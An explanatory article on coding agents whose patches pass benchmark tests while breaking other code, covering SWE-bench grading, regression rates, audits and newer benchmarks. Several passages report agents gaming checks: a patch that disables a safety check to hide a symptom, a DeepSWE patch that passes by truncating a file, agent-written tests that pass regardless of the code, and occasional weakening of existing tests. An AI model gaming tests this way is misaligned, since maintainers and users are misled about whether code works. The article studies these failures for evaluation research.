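# Coding agents that pass targeted tests while breaking the wider codebase

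## How a code change is tested, and what the tests leave out

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that edits software on request. Someone describes a fault or a wanted feature in ordinary language, and the agent changes the files and usually runs some commands to see the effect. The usual evidence that the work is done is that certain tests pass, but an agent can make the requested change, pass the tests for that change, and still break another part of the program or leave two parts that no longer work together. How often anyone notices these problems depends a good deal on which tests ran.

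A codebase is the collection of files that make up a program. Most of the code is in functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result, and functions in one file call functions in another. The interface between two pieces of code is what one relies on in the other: the function's name, its inputs (arguments), the type of value it returns, and any expected behaviour, such as returning prices without tax. Programmers write down only part of the interface. A patch is a set of edits to a codebase submitted as one change. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with the expected one, and a codebase's tests make up its test suite. Many projects also use continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the program and runs tests on each submitted change, so that failures show up before or soon after the change becomes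 part of the shared code.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

The common grading procedure comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (patches that developers had proposed) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue and changed test files. For each one, they ran the tests in the changed files twice, once on the old code and once with the developers' own fix, called the reference patch.

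A test that fails on the old code and passes after the reference patch is a fail-to-pass test, or targeted test, and it checks the requested change. A test that passes both before and after the patch is a pass-to-pass test, or regression test, and it checks existing behaviour that the change should leave alone. The benchmark ignores tests that fail after the reference patch. A regression is a test that passed before a change and fails after it, or the broken behaviour that such a test reveals. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels describe a test relative to two particular versions of the code, and that only running the test on both versions can establish them. A targeted test for one change can therefore become a regression test for later changes.

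After further filtering, 2,294 tasks remained. In each one, the agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, which Epoch AI describes as the view of a repository maintainer. It does not receive the developers' new tests.

1. The grading program restores the codebase to its state before the developers' fix and installs it in a sealed software environment.
2. It adds the developers' test files.
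3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit, the program tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the developers edited for their fix, and no others.
5. It accepts the patch only if every targeted test and every regression test on the task's list appears in the log as passed. A missing test counts as a failure.

The median task has one targeted test and 51 regression tests, in a codebase of about 400,000 lines. Later benchmarks adopted the scheme for other languages and longer tasks, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026). For example, *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results under the same rule for Java.

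The rule is strict, and it throws information away. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a half-finished fix, a patch that causes regressions and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count equally as failures. So a score of, say, 70% does not reveal how many of the remaining patches did the requested work and broke something else. Jimenez and colleagues did separate these cases for their 2023 models. Here are the counts for the 1,078 patches by Claude 2, an Anthropic model of that year, that they could apply and run, under their own names for the outcomes:

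| | All targeted tests pass | Some pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regression tests pass | Resolved: 110 | Partially resolved: 15 | No-op: 471 |
| At least one regression test fails | Breaking resolved: 26 | Work in progress: 20 | Regression: 436 |

In the left column, 26 of the 136 patches that passed every targeted test (about 19%) broke at least one regression test. This rate is weak evidence about current agents, because Claude 2 wrote each patch in one go from a limited selection of files and could not run anything. The explanation may still apply, though. In many of the patches that passed only some of the tests, the change was right for the immediate issue but did not account for other modules that used the changed code.

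The 471 no-ops passed every regression test but did nothing for the issue. A patch that changes nothing would also pass, so regression tests are not a useful grade on their own. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found the same limit when it trimmed unneeded edits from agents' patches by undoing them one at a time and checking whether tests still passed. If the study had checked only the old regression tests, it would have removed 2,540 pieces of code, across 6,724 patches, that its fuller check had marked as needed.

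### One broken caller, three outcomes

A small invented case shows where a break can slip through. A shop's program has a file `prices.py` with a function `find_price`, which returns the price of an item as a number. Another file, `invoice.py`, calls that function and multiplies the result by the quantity:

```
find_price("lamp")      gives  12.5
find_price("lamp") * 3  gives  37.5
```

The shop starts selling abroad, and an issue asks that `find_price` return the currency along with the amount. The agent edits `prices.py` accordingly. The targeted test asks for the price of a lamp, expects the pair 12.5 and "EUR", and passes. But the agent has changed the function's return type from a number to a pair, which is a change of interface, and it has left `invoice.py` as it was:

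```
find_price("lamp")      gives  (12.5, "EUR")
find_price("lamp") * 3  gives  (12.5, "EUR", 12.5, "EUR", 12.5, "EUR")
```

Python reports no error here, because multiplying a pair by three is legal and repeats the pair three times, so every invoice is now wrong. In this example, the developers' own fix changed `prices.py` in the same way but also updated `invoice.py`, so that totals stayed the same.

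Suppose first that a test of the invoice total is in the same file as the new price test. It passed before the change and passes with the reference patch, so it is on the list of regression tests. It checks for 37.5 but gets six values, so it fails and the grading program rejects the patch.

Now suppose that the invoice test exists but is in a separate test file. The developers had no reason to edit that file, since invoices were supposed to stay the same, so step 4 skips it and the benchmark accepts the patch. Tests of behaviour that nobody meant to change are often skipped in this way, because they are in files that nobody had reason to edit. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real case from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for session data to be encoded in an older format under a certain setting.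 An agent's patch did this and passed the graded tests, but it failed another of the developers' tests, which exercised the old decoding function, because the new encoder's output was incompatible with the old decoder. On average over three agents, 7.8% of accepted patches, including this one, failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests.

This second outcome is partly an artefact of the benchmark. A company whose continuous integration runs the full suite on every change would have caught the invoice bug within minutes or hours. But *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) notes that running all the tests before submitting is too slow for an agent in a large codebase, while running only those near the edited files misses indirect dependencies. Continuous integration systems have a similar problem, and engineers have long worked on methods for selecting which tests to run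 after a change.

In the third outcome, nobody ever wrote an invoice test, so the patch passes even when every existing test is run. Peng and colleagues collected eleven real defects of this kind in JupyterLab (an editor for data analysis), Luanti (a game engine) and OpenRA (a strategy game). For each defect, they took the repaired program, undid the repair to bring the defect back, and ran a fixed set of the project's existing tests on both versions. The tests passed on both. One defect put white text on a nearly white label, which a person would spot at once. The researchers included only defects that no existing test caught, so the eleven cases cannot show how common such defects are. The cases are also skewed towards faults visible on a screen.

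### Two regression rates

The breaks that regression tests catch can be counted by test or by task. The test-level regression rate is the number of broken regression tests divided by the total number of regression tests, with both counts summed over all tasks. The task-level rate is the share of tasks in which the patch broke at least one regression test.

The test-level and task-level rates can rank two runs in opposite orders. In a hypothetical run of ten tasks with 200 regression tests each, one patch breaks 150 tests and the other nine break none. In a second run on the same tasks, five patches break one test each. The first run's test-level rate is 30 times as high as the second's, but its task-level rate is only one-fifth as high. The last row of the table gives real figures from Alonso and colleagues, who ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, on 100 tasks and got 86 non-empty patches.

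| Run | Tests broken | Test-level rate | Tasks with a break | Task-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch breaks 150 tests | 150 of 2,000 | 7.5% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Five patches break one test each | 5 of 2,000 | 0.25% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Alonso and colleagues, agent without added help | 562 of 9,245 | 6.08% | 26 of 86 | 30.2% |

Alonso and colleagues prefer the test-level rate because breaking 322 tests is different from breaking one. That is fair, but a few patches can heavily affect the rate. In their run, two patches to the astronomy library Astropy failed all of their regression tests (322 and 80), accounting for 402 of the 562 failures. Leaving them out lowers the test-level rate from 6.08% to about 1.8% but hardly changes the task-level rate (24 of 84, or 29%). Because it pools tests across tasks, the test-level rate also gives more weight to projects with many tests. In SWE-bench,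 a task from the plotting library Matplotlib has 242 regression tests on average, while one from the web framework Flask has about 33.

Neither rate measures harm to users. A typo in a file that everything loads can make hundreds of tests fail, but a developer would find it in a minute, while a single failing test may mean that every customer's invoice is wrong. The task-level rate is probably more useful for deciding whether to trust the next patch without review. The test-level rate then helps distinguish widespread breakage from small mistakes.

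Studies define "resolved" differently, which can make comparisons misleading. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as resolved only if the patch passes both sets of tests. Alonso and colleagues require only the targeted tests to pass, so a patch can count as resolved even if it breaks many other parts of the codebase.

### What a pass can prove

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presented a subset of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers, says that an edit solves the issue if the targeted tests pass, and that it has not broken unrelated parts of the code if the regression tests pass. This is a reasonable working convention, but passing the tests does not prove either conclusion.

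A correct change can fail a test because some of the tests are themselves wrong. OpenAI found that tests in the original benchmark were often too specific, or even unrelated to the issue, so they could reject correct solutions. The human review did not fix this. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports an audit of the 27.6% of the human-reviewed subset that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. The share for the whole subset is surely lower, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed.

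A regression test can fail even when the code is correct. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests to reproduce a bug, describes a case from Catch2, a testing tool for C++. An agent wrote four tests that correctly failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. But Catch2 already had a test that compares the tool's entire printed output with a saved copy. The four new tests added lines to that output and changed the totals, so the old test failed even with the correct fix in place. This is a regression by the definition above, although only the saved copy was out of date.

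Passing the tests is never enough to show that a patch is correct, because a test checks particular results on particular inputs, and a program of any size accepts far more inputs than anyone can list. Wang and colleagues therefore use a term from research on automatic program repair and call a patch plausible if it passes the tests used to grade it, whether or not it is correct. Plausibility depends on those tests, so the same invoice-breaking patch is plausible in the second and third outcomes but not in the first. A grade also covers only one patch on one frozen copy of the code, so it cannot reveal failures that appear only after someone merges two patches.

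This matters more when a test result is used as a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. If the reward is 1 when the targeted test passes and 0 otherwise, the agent in the shop example raises its reward from 0 to 1 with the same edit that ruins every invoice. If the reward also required the invoice test to pass, that edit would get 0, but someone must already have written that test, and the training setup must run it.

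## Audits of patches that a benchmark had accepted

An audit rechecks patches that a benchmark has accepted, using more of the developers' tests, newly written tests, or people who read the code. Wang and colleagues used all three methods on patches from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three systems from 2024. Each system had attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked, and the benchmark had accepted 877 of the 1,500 attempts.

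### Running all the test files

The simplest check is to run the test files that SWE-bench skips. The researchers ran every available test file with the agent's patch and with the reference patch, then looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. They repeated those tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. They also excluded failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

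| System | Accepted patches | Wrong | Resolution rate before | Resolution rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

In total, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong, and the resolution rate fell by an average of 4.5 points. Wang and colleagues describe all 68 as regressions, and most of them probably are. But they compared the agent's patch with the reference patch, not with the old code, so the count could include a few patches that failed only tests the old code also failed.

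Finding these faults took little effort because the tests already existed. The researchers recommend that benchmarks run all the developers' tests by default and leave out only those about style.

### PatchDiff, a search for untested differences

To look for wrong patches that pass every existing test, the researchers built PatchDiff, a program that has a language model write new tests on which the agent's patch and the reference patch give different results. It works in five steps:

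1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of calls that leads from each test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself part of a test becomes a target. The developers' tests call this function directly, so the developers probably had definite expectations of it.
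3. It keeps at most ten targets per patch, preferring those with the shortest chains.
4. For each target, it gives GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, both patches, the surrounding code and an example chain from each version. The model compares the patches and writes ten test files, each meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. If tests in a file fail with both, the model gets up to two chances to repair them.
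5. It discards tests that enter the program through some other function, and runs each remaining test 20 times on each version. A test survives if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last rule is a little lenient. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits, that the rule requires stable results only on the passing side. A single failure in 20 runs on the other side counts as a difference.

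A case from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, shows what such a test can find. SymPy raises an error if a user tries to create a point in the plane with an imaginary coordinate. It checks the coordinates with the function `im`, which returns the imaginary part of a number, and raises the error if Python treats the result as true (zero counts as false). But when users switch off SymPy's automatic evaluation, `im` returns something that Python treats as true for every number, even 1. Creating the point (1, 2) therefore failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The issue listed in the benchmark as sympy-22714 reported this error.

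The reference patch changed the check so that it asks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch left the faulty check as it was and put it under a condition, `if evaluate:`, so that it no longer runs when evaluation is off:

| Point, with evaluation off | Old code | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | wrongly refused | accepted | accepted |
| (i, 1) | refused | wrongly accepted | refused |

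The agent's patch removed the reported symptom by switching off a safeguard. The graded tests did not cover the case in the second row, so the benchmark accepted the patch. PatchDiff's test creates the point (i, 1) with evaluation off and checks for an error, which only the reference patch raises.

Across the three systems, PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 accepted patches (29.6%). The full-suite run did not flag most of these. Wu and colleagues worked out the overlap from the published counts: both checks flagged 45 patches, the full suite alone flagged 23, PatchDiff alone flagged 215, and neither flagged 594.

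A difference does not always mean that a patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand. One researcher judged each patch against the issue text, the code and the test results, and consulted a second when in doubt. They found that 22 patches (28.6%) were certainly wrong and 4 were certainly correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issue text did not specify the detail on which the two patches differed. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests.

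The paper gives two figures for how far all these faults together inflate the resolution rate: 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the introduction and results. The calculation is short enough to check:

```
22/77 of the 260 differing patches              about 74
wrong patches that only the full suite caught         23
total wrong                                     about 97  (11% of 877)
97 out of 1,500 attempts                        about 6.5 points
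```

Using the rounded 11.0% gives 6.4, but the counts do not give 6.2. A slightly better estimate would start with the 68 patches that the full suite had already shown to be wrong. Of the 66 inspected patches that had passed the full suite, 11 were wrong. Applying that share to all 215 patches that passed it adds about 36, bringing the total to 104 wrong patches, or 6.9 points.

These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty about the 51 undecided patches, which every version of the calculation treats as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31% instead of 11%. Wu and colleagues report only the counts and do not extrapolate, which is safer.

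### Broken, incomplete or only different

The total from an audit can mix patches that break existing behaviour, patches that do only part of what the issue asked, and patches that merely behave differently from the reference patch. Only a patch that breaks existing behaviour has damaged the wider codebase, so it is worth separating them. The 77 inspected patches divide as follows:

| Judgment | Patches | Example |
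|---|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks existing behaviour | 11 | SymPy no longer refuses an imaginary coordinate |
| Wrong: adds an unneeded change that does damage | 3 | A repeated line in Django puts duplicate items in a list |
| Wrong: meets only part of the request | 6 | A setting in scikit-learn still causes an error for some of the values it should allow |
| Wrong: plain coding error | 2 | New code in SymPy refers to an error type that is not defined there |
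| Undecided | 51 | A reloaded Matplotlib figure has lost its canvas |
| Correct | 4 | The difference came from a change in the reference patch that the issue did not need |

Including those with unneeded changes, 14 of the 22 wrong patches broke something the agent had not been asked to touch. The sample is small, but it suggests that breakage is at least as common as incomplete work among the faults PatchDiff can find. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from something the agent had added and the developers had not, and in only 4 from something the agent had left out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

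The Matplotlib case shows why so many patches stayed undecided. Saving a figure to disk failed because the canvas it is drawn on cannot be saved. CodeStory's patch drops the canvas when saving and leaves it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle this problem. With the developers' fix, the canvas is still available after loading. A program that needs the canvas then would fail with CodeStory's patch, but the issue did not specify that it should be available. The 29.6% share of patches that behave differently is therefore not a fault rate.

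### Re-audits with stronger tests and newer models

Results about systems from 2024 may not hold for current ones, and researchers have since audited newer patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write new tests for each issue to strengthen the benchmark. They then traced which lines of code depend on the changed lines and added tests for any that the new tests had not reached. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed the existing tests, then wrote more tests to catch them.

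Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. There are three reasons to read the 19.8% with care.

The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests were too strict, because they required details specific to the reference patch. The 19.8% figure already reflects corrections to these tests. Excluding those tasks entirely leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

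The tests were also not designed to find damage elsewhere in the codebase. The search for dependent lines covers only the function or class that the patch changed, so it would miss a broken caller in another file, like the invoice in the shop example. The researchers classified 100 rejected patches, of which 47 contained faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. They had no category for broken existing behaviour.

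Some of the rejected patches may be different without being wrong. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text before passing it on, which matters only if someone has set a number as the password. The issue was a request for a new way of passing the password, and the researchers' summary of it does not mention numbers.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) examined accepted patches one at a time. GPT-5.5 split the task description into separate requirements and wrote a test for any requirement that the patch appeared to violate. The test had to pass with the reference patch and fail with the coding agent's. A second agent then discarded any test that checked for something the task description didn't require.

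For SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers generated fresh patches with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Here are the results beside the earlier ones:

| Added check | Patches | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All the developers' tests | Three systems of 2024, Verified | 68 of 877 (7.8%) |
| Tests from UTBoost, an earlier project | 30 leading entries at the end of 2025, Verified | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) |
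| Strengthened tests | The same 11,041 patches | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| Tests written for each patch | GPT-5.6 Sol, Verified | 61 of 805 (7.6%) |
| Tests written for each patch | GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro | 219 of 751 (29.2%) |

The 7.8% and 7.6% figures do not show whether anything has changed, because one counts failures of existing tests and the other counts requirements that a model judged the patch to have violated. The two middle Verified results show how much the method matters, since two sets of added tests rejected 1% and 20% of the same patches. An even older manual audit, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% of 251 passing patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 were wrong, but that figure is not comparable either. Measuring a trend would require applying one method to both old and new patches, which none of these audits does. They do show that hidden faults have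 not disappeared as scores have risen, since GPT-5.6 Sol's resolution rate on Verified fell from 80.5% to 74.4%.

The gap between Verified and Pro is easier to interpret because Yao and colleagues used the same model and method for both. Tasks in Pro need larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files, and their descriptions list more requirements, so a patch can probably fail in more ways.

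Writing better tests from the start does not seem to solve the problem either. The DeepSWE benchmark uses tasks and tests written from scratch, partly to avoid weak tests, but TestJack rejected 1,240 of the 2,848 patches it had accepted (43.5%). In one DeepSWE task, the test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. An agent's patch passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

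These rates still depend on how a model interprets the task description. To save work, Yao and colleagues also tried reusing the tests found for one patch on other patches for the same task. The full audit confirmed only 49% of the resulting rejections, and they attribute most of the disagreement to unclear descriptions.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Benchmarks also reject patches that work, as OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI picked 138 tasks on which its models' results varied between repeated runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Of these tasks, 59.4%, or about 82, had over-strict tests, which means that at least 16% of the tasks in the whole benchmark do.

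In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) reports that an automated check flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Over-strict tests were among the main causes. Some researchers now drop tasks before using the benchmark. For example, *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes 113 of the 731 based on public audits, mostly because the task descriptions are underspecified.

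Aggarwal and Hu also did their own search for over-strict tests. In one Django task, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year, and the issue's only requirement was that it not crash. The targeted test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the date as the user typed it, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

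The researchers had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task description with its targeted tests and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks where the researchers already knew whether the tests were over-strict, the models flagged 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and 4% of the others. They then flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro.

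To test these flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed targeted tests but no regression tests. The patches came from 30 leading entries on Verified, and 61% passed the loosened tests. Loosening a test lets more patches through even when the original test was sound, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, the entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks each, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. The researchers call this an upper bound.

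In their data, 90% of the failing patches on flagged tasks failed only the targeted tests, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. Damage to existing behaviour may therefore contribute to up to half of the failures once tasks with unfair tests are excluded.

The two kinds of error have opposite effects on a benchmark score. Yu and colleagues' tests lower a leading entry's score by 14.6 points on average, and Aggarwal and Hu's would raise a typical entry's score by at most about 9. A score could therefore be roughly right even though many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Such a score may be good enough for ranking systems, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept a particular patch.

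An audit that searches for only one kind of error therefore gives a lopsided picture. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) searches for both kinds in 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. To show that a test is too strict, the auditing model must write an alternative fix that the test rejects. To show that a test is too weak, it must produce a case that exposes a faulty patch. The judgment that an alternative fix is reasonable is still only a model's opinion. The paper also reports 588 attempts to repair a task, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to its description. Only 184 of them passed a second audit.

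### Faults that an audit leaves uncounted

For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass, as Wu and colleagues note. An audit therefore gives a lower bound on the number of faulty patches, if the added tests are fair. The true number may be much higher. In Wang and colleagues' audit, nobody inspected the 594 patches that neither check had flagged. PatchDiff used a small model, tried at most ten functions per patch and considered only functions that the developers' tests already called. It also cannot find a fault that the agent's patch shares with the reference patch, because the two then behave alike. These audits are possible only in hindsight, because an agent working on an open issue has no reference patch to compare with, only the existing tests and any it writes itself.

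None of these audits measures how much the faults matter to users. The SymPy fault appears only when someone turns evaluation off and enters an imaginary coordinate. The Django patch whose new session data did not work with the old decoder could stop a website from recognising logged-in users. The audits count each as one wrong patch. Judging how serious a fault is requires knowing how people use the program, which is one reason to ask maintainers to judge patches that pass.

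## Benchmarks that count regressions, in single changes and over long histories

The audits rechecked only patches that a benchmark had accepted, so they left out every patch that failed for breaking something. Several benchmarks published in 2026 report those breaks separately. TensorBench and WideSWE grade one change at a time. SWE-CI and a few others have an agent work on the same program for many rounds, so the agent's mistakes are still in the code when the next request arrives.

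### One change to one program: TensorBench

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gives agents 199 tasks on Scorch, an open-source library for calculations on tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. Scorch copies the interface of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and translates each calculation into C++ code in several stages. The agent must add a feature in 194 of the tasks and reorganise code without changing its behaviour in the other five.

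The agent writes its own tests for the new feature, and there are no hidden tests. The grading program runs the agent's tests together with all of Scorch's existing ones (160 to 280 test functions, depending on the version) and passes the patch only if none fails. In the shop example, the grading program would have run the invoice test whichever file it was in. The existing tests are fairly demanding. A typical one fills tensors with random numbers, runs an operation on them in several storage formats and compares the results with PyTorch's.

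Each task description tells the agent not to run the test suite. Nothing enforces this, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran tests in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. Still, the results mostly show what agents break when they don't run the test suite.

Yan and Kjolstad classify each failure in two ways: by whether the patch broke an existing test, and by how many of the agent's own tests passed. The grading rule gives these outcomes:

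| | All of the agent's tests pass | Some pass | None pass | Agent added no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No existing test breaks | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| At least one existing test breaks | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

An agent that changes nothing and adds no tests therefore succeeds, as it would in SWE-bench if only the regression tests counted. Here are the results for the seven agents. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because a patch that breaks an existing test always fails.

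| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test | Share of failures with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 129 (64.8%) | 32 (16.1%) | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 117 (58.8%) | 47 (23.6%) | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 (42.7%) | 54 (27.1%) | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 (38.7%) | 73 (36.7%) | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 (36.2%) | 56 (28.1%) | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 (31.7%) | 89 (44.7%) | 65.4% |
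| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 44 (22.1%) | 90 (45.2%) | 58.1% |

Depending on the agent, 44.1% to 65.4% of failures include regressions, but this share is a poor way to compare agents because it also depends on how often they fail for other reasons. The task-level regression rate in the third column is more useful. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex have nearly the same share, but Claude Opus 4.7 broke existing tests on 16% of tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex on 28%. GPT-5.4 passed five more tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex, but also broke existing tests on 17 more.

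GPT-5.5 broke something in 47 patches. In 19 of these (40%), every test the agent had written passed but an older test broke. No other agent had as many failures of this kind. Like the currency change in the shop example, they would have been missed by an agent that relied on its own tests.

The failures without a regression are often near misses. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 added dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero. All 187 existing tests passed, as did 52 of the 53 tests the agent wrote. The last one failed because the new code converted 64-bit numbers to less precise 32-bit ones. The agent would have found the fault by running that test.

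The pass rates are probably too high because the agents write the tests for the new features. Yan and Kjolstad had two models check all the runs for empty patches and worthless tests. Among the runs with a settled verdict, 25.5% of Qwen3-Coder's and 17.9% of Gemini's included a test that would pass whatever the code did. This matters less for the regression rates, which depend on the developers' tests. Agents could have lowered their regression rates by weakening those tests, but the two models found this in at most 1.8% of any agent's runs.

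The bigger limitation is that all 199 tasks concern one program, Scorch. Many require edits to code that nearly all of its operations use, so a small mistake can make many tests fail. Agents may well break less in a program whose parts depend less on each other.

### One change across several repositories: WideSWE

A repository holds the files and change history of one project, and some requests affect several repositories. For example, Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' programs, has separate libraries for Go, Python and Ruby. A new rule about how programs pass on tracing data has to go into all three. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 such tasks built from real changes, half of them bug fixes and half new features. In 96 tasks, one repository supplies something that another relies on, so the two must agree on an interface. In the other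 24, each repository needs its own version of the same behaviour.

The agent receives a single request and a workspace containing all the repositories, and it may run any tests. The hidden tests consist of 2,815 targeted tests and 22,139 regression tests across 253 repositories that need changes. A task counts as solved only if all its repositories pass all their tests. The researchers loosened or removed unjustified test requirements in 88 tasks, so over-strict tests should be less of a problem than in SWE-bench.

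The seven tested configurations each paired a model with a program that lets it read files and run commands. One used OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the other six used Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Repositories passing all targeted tests | Repositories passing all regression tests | Regression tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 42.50% | 65.61% | 90.95% | 98.84% |
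| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.50% | 57.31% | 92.31% | 93.15% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.00% | 56.13% | 90.95% | 92.75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code | 32.50% | 60.08% | 85.07% | 92.85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.67% | 50.20% | 85.07% | 96.40% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.00% | 41.11% | 84.16% | 93.19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.83% | 16.60% | 95.93% | 97.18% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the best record on regressions by repository, but it also solved the fewest tasks. In 52% of its failed tasks, it identified the necessary change but did not make it. Like the no-ops in SWE-bench, those attempts had little chance to break anything, which helps explain the model's regression record.

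The last two columns show that the two ways of counting regressions can give very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 5 broke something in the same share of repositories, about 9%, but Claude Opus 5 broke 7.25% of the individual tests, compared with 1.16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few patches that made whole groups of tests fail could explain the difference.

All seven configurations broke existing tests more often when adding features than when fixing bugs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, broke tests in 7% of repositories when fixing bugs and in 22% when adding features. One plausible reason is that the features generally required larger changes, judging by the developers' own patches.

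Few tasks failed because of regression tests alone. More often, the agent finished the work in one repository but not in another. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI failed 69 tasks, and in 48 of them at least one repository passed all its targeted tests while another did not. This can leave the program as broken as a regression would, because one part now depends on something that the other does not provide. In a task on the Godot game engine's connection to Sentry, the agent traced the fault to the code in Godot that calls Sentry's library, but changed only the library, which passed all 11 of its targeted tests.

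Two components can also be compatible with each other but fail to meet the specification. Another Sentry task required two services to exchange information about an exception (a program error) as a structured record with a type and an optional module name. The agent changed both the sender and the receiver to use plain text instead. Its own tests passed because they also used plain text, but the receiver rejected properly structured requests and passed only one of its six targeted tests.

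In a case from Symfony, a web framework, the agent changed existing behaviour while connecting one component to another. It delegated object creation to a new component but let that component's exceptions reach callers. Existing callers expected Symfony's own exceptions, so the agent had changed part of an interface they relied on.

Wang and colleagues tested whether narrower assignments help by running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI on 89 of the tasks in two ways. In joint work, one run could see and change all the repositories. In independent work, each repository had its own run, which received the same request but could see only that repository.

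| | Joint work | Independent work |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 36 of 89 | 32 of 89 |
| Bug fixes solved | 10 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Features solved | 26 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| Repositories passing all regression tests | 89.63% | 85.37% |
| Regression tests passed | 98.63% | 97.86% |
| Model requests per task | 94.7 | 296.6 |

Separate runs for each repository mainly helped with those that the joint run had left untouched. They succeeded on 12 of those 20 repositories, but on only 5 of the 53 that the joint run had changed and got wrong. In the task with the Go, Python and Ruby libraries, for instance, the joint run finished only the Go library, while separate runs finished all three.

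When the agent worked on each repository separately, it lacked information about the other side of the interface. In a task for Ansible, a tool for managing servers, one repository had to collect records of finished jobs from a service in another. In the joint run, the agent read the service's code and used the correct table and a field called `started_at`. In the independent run, the agent could not see that code, so it guessed a different table and a field called `started`.

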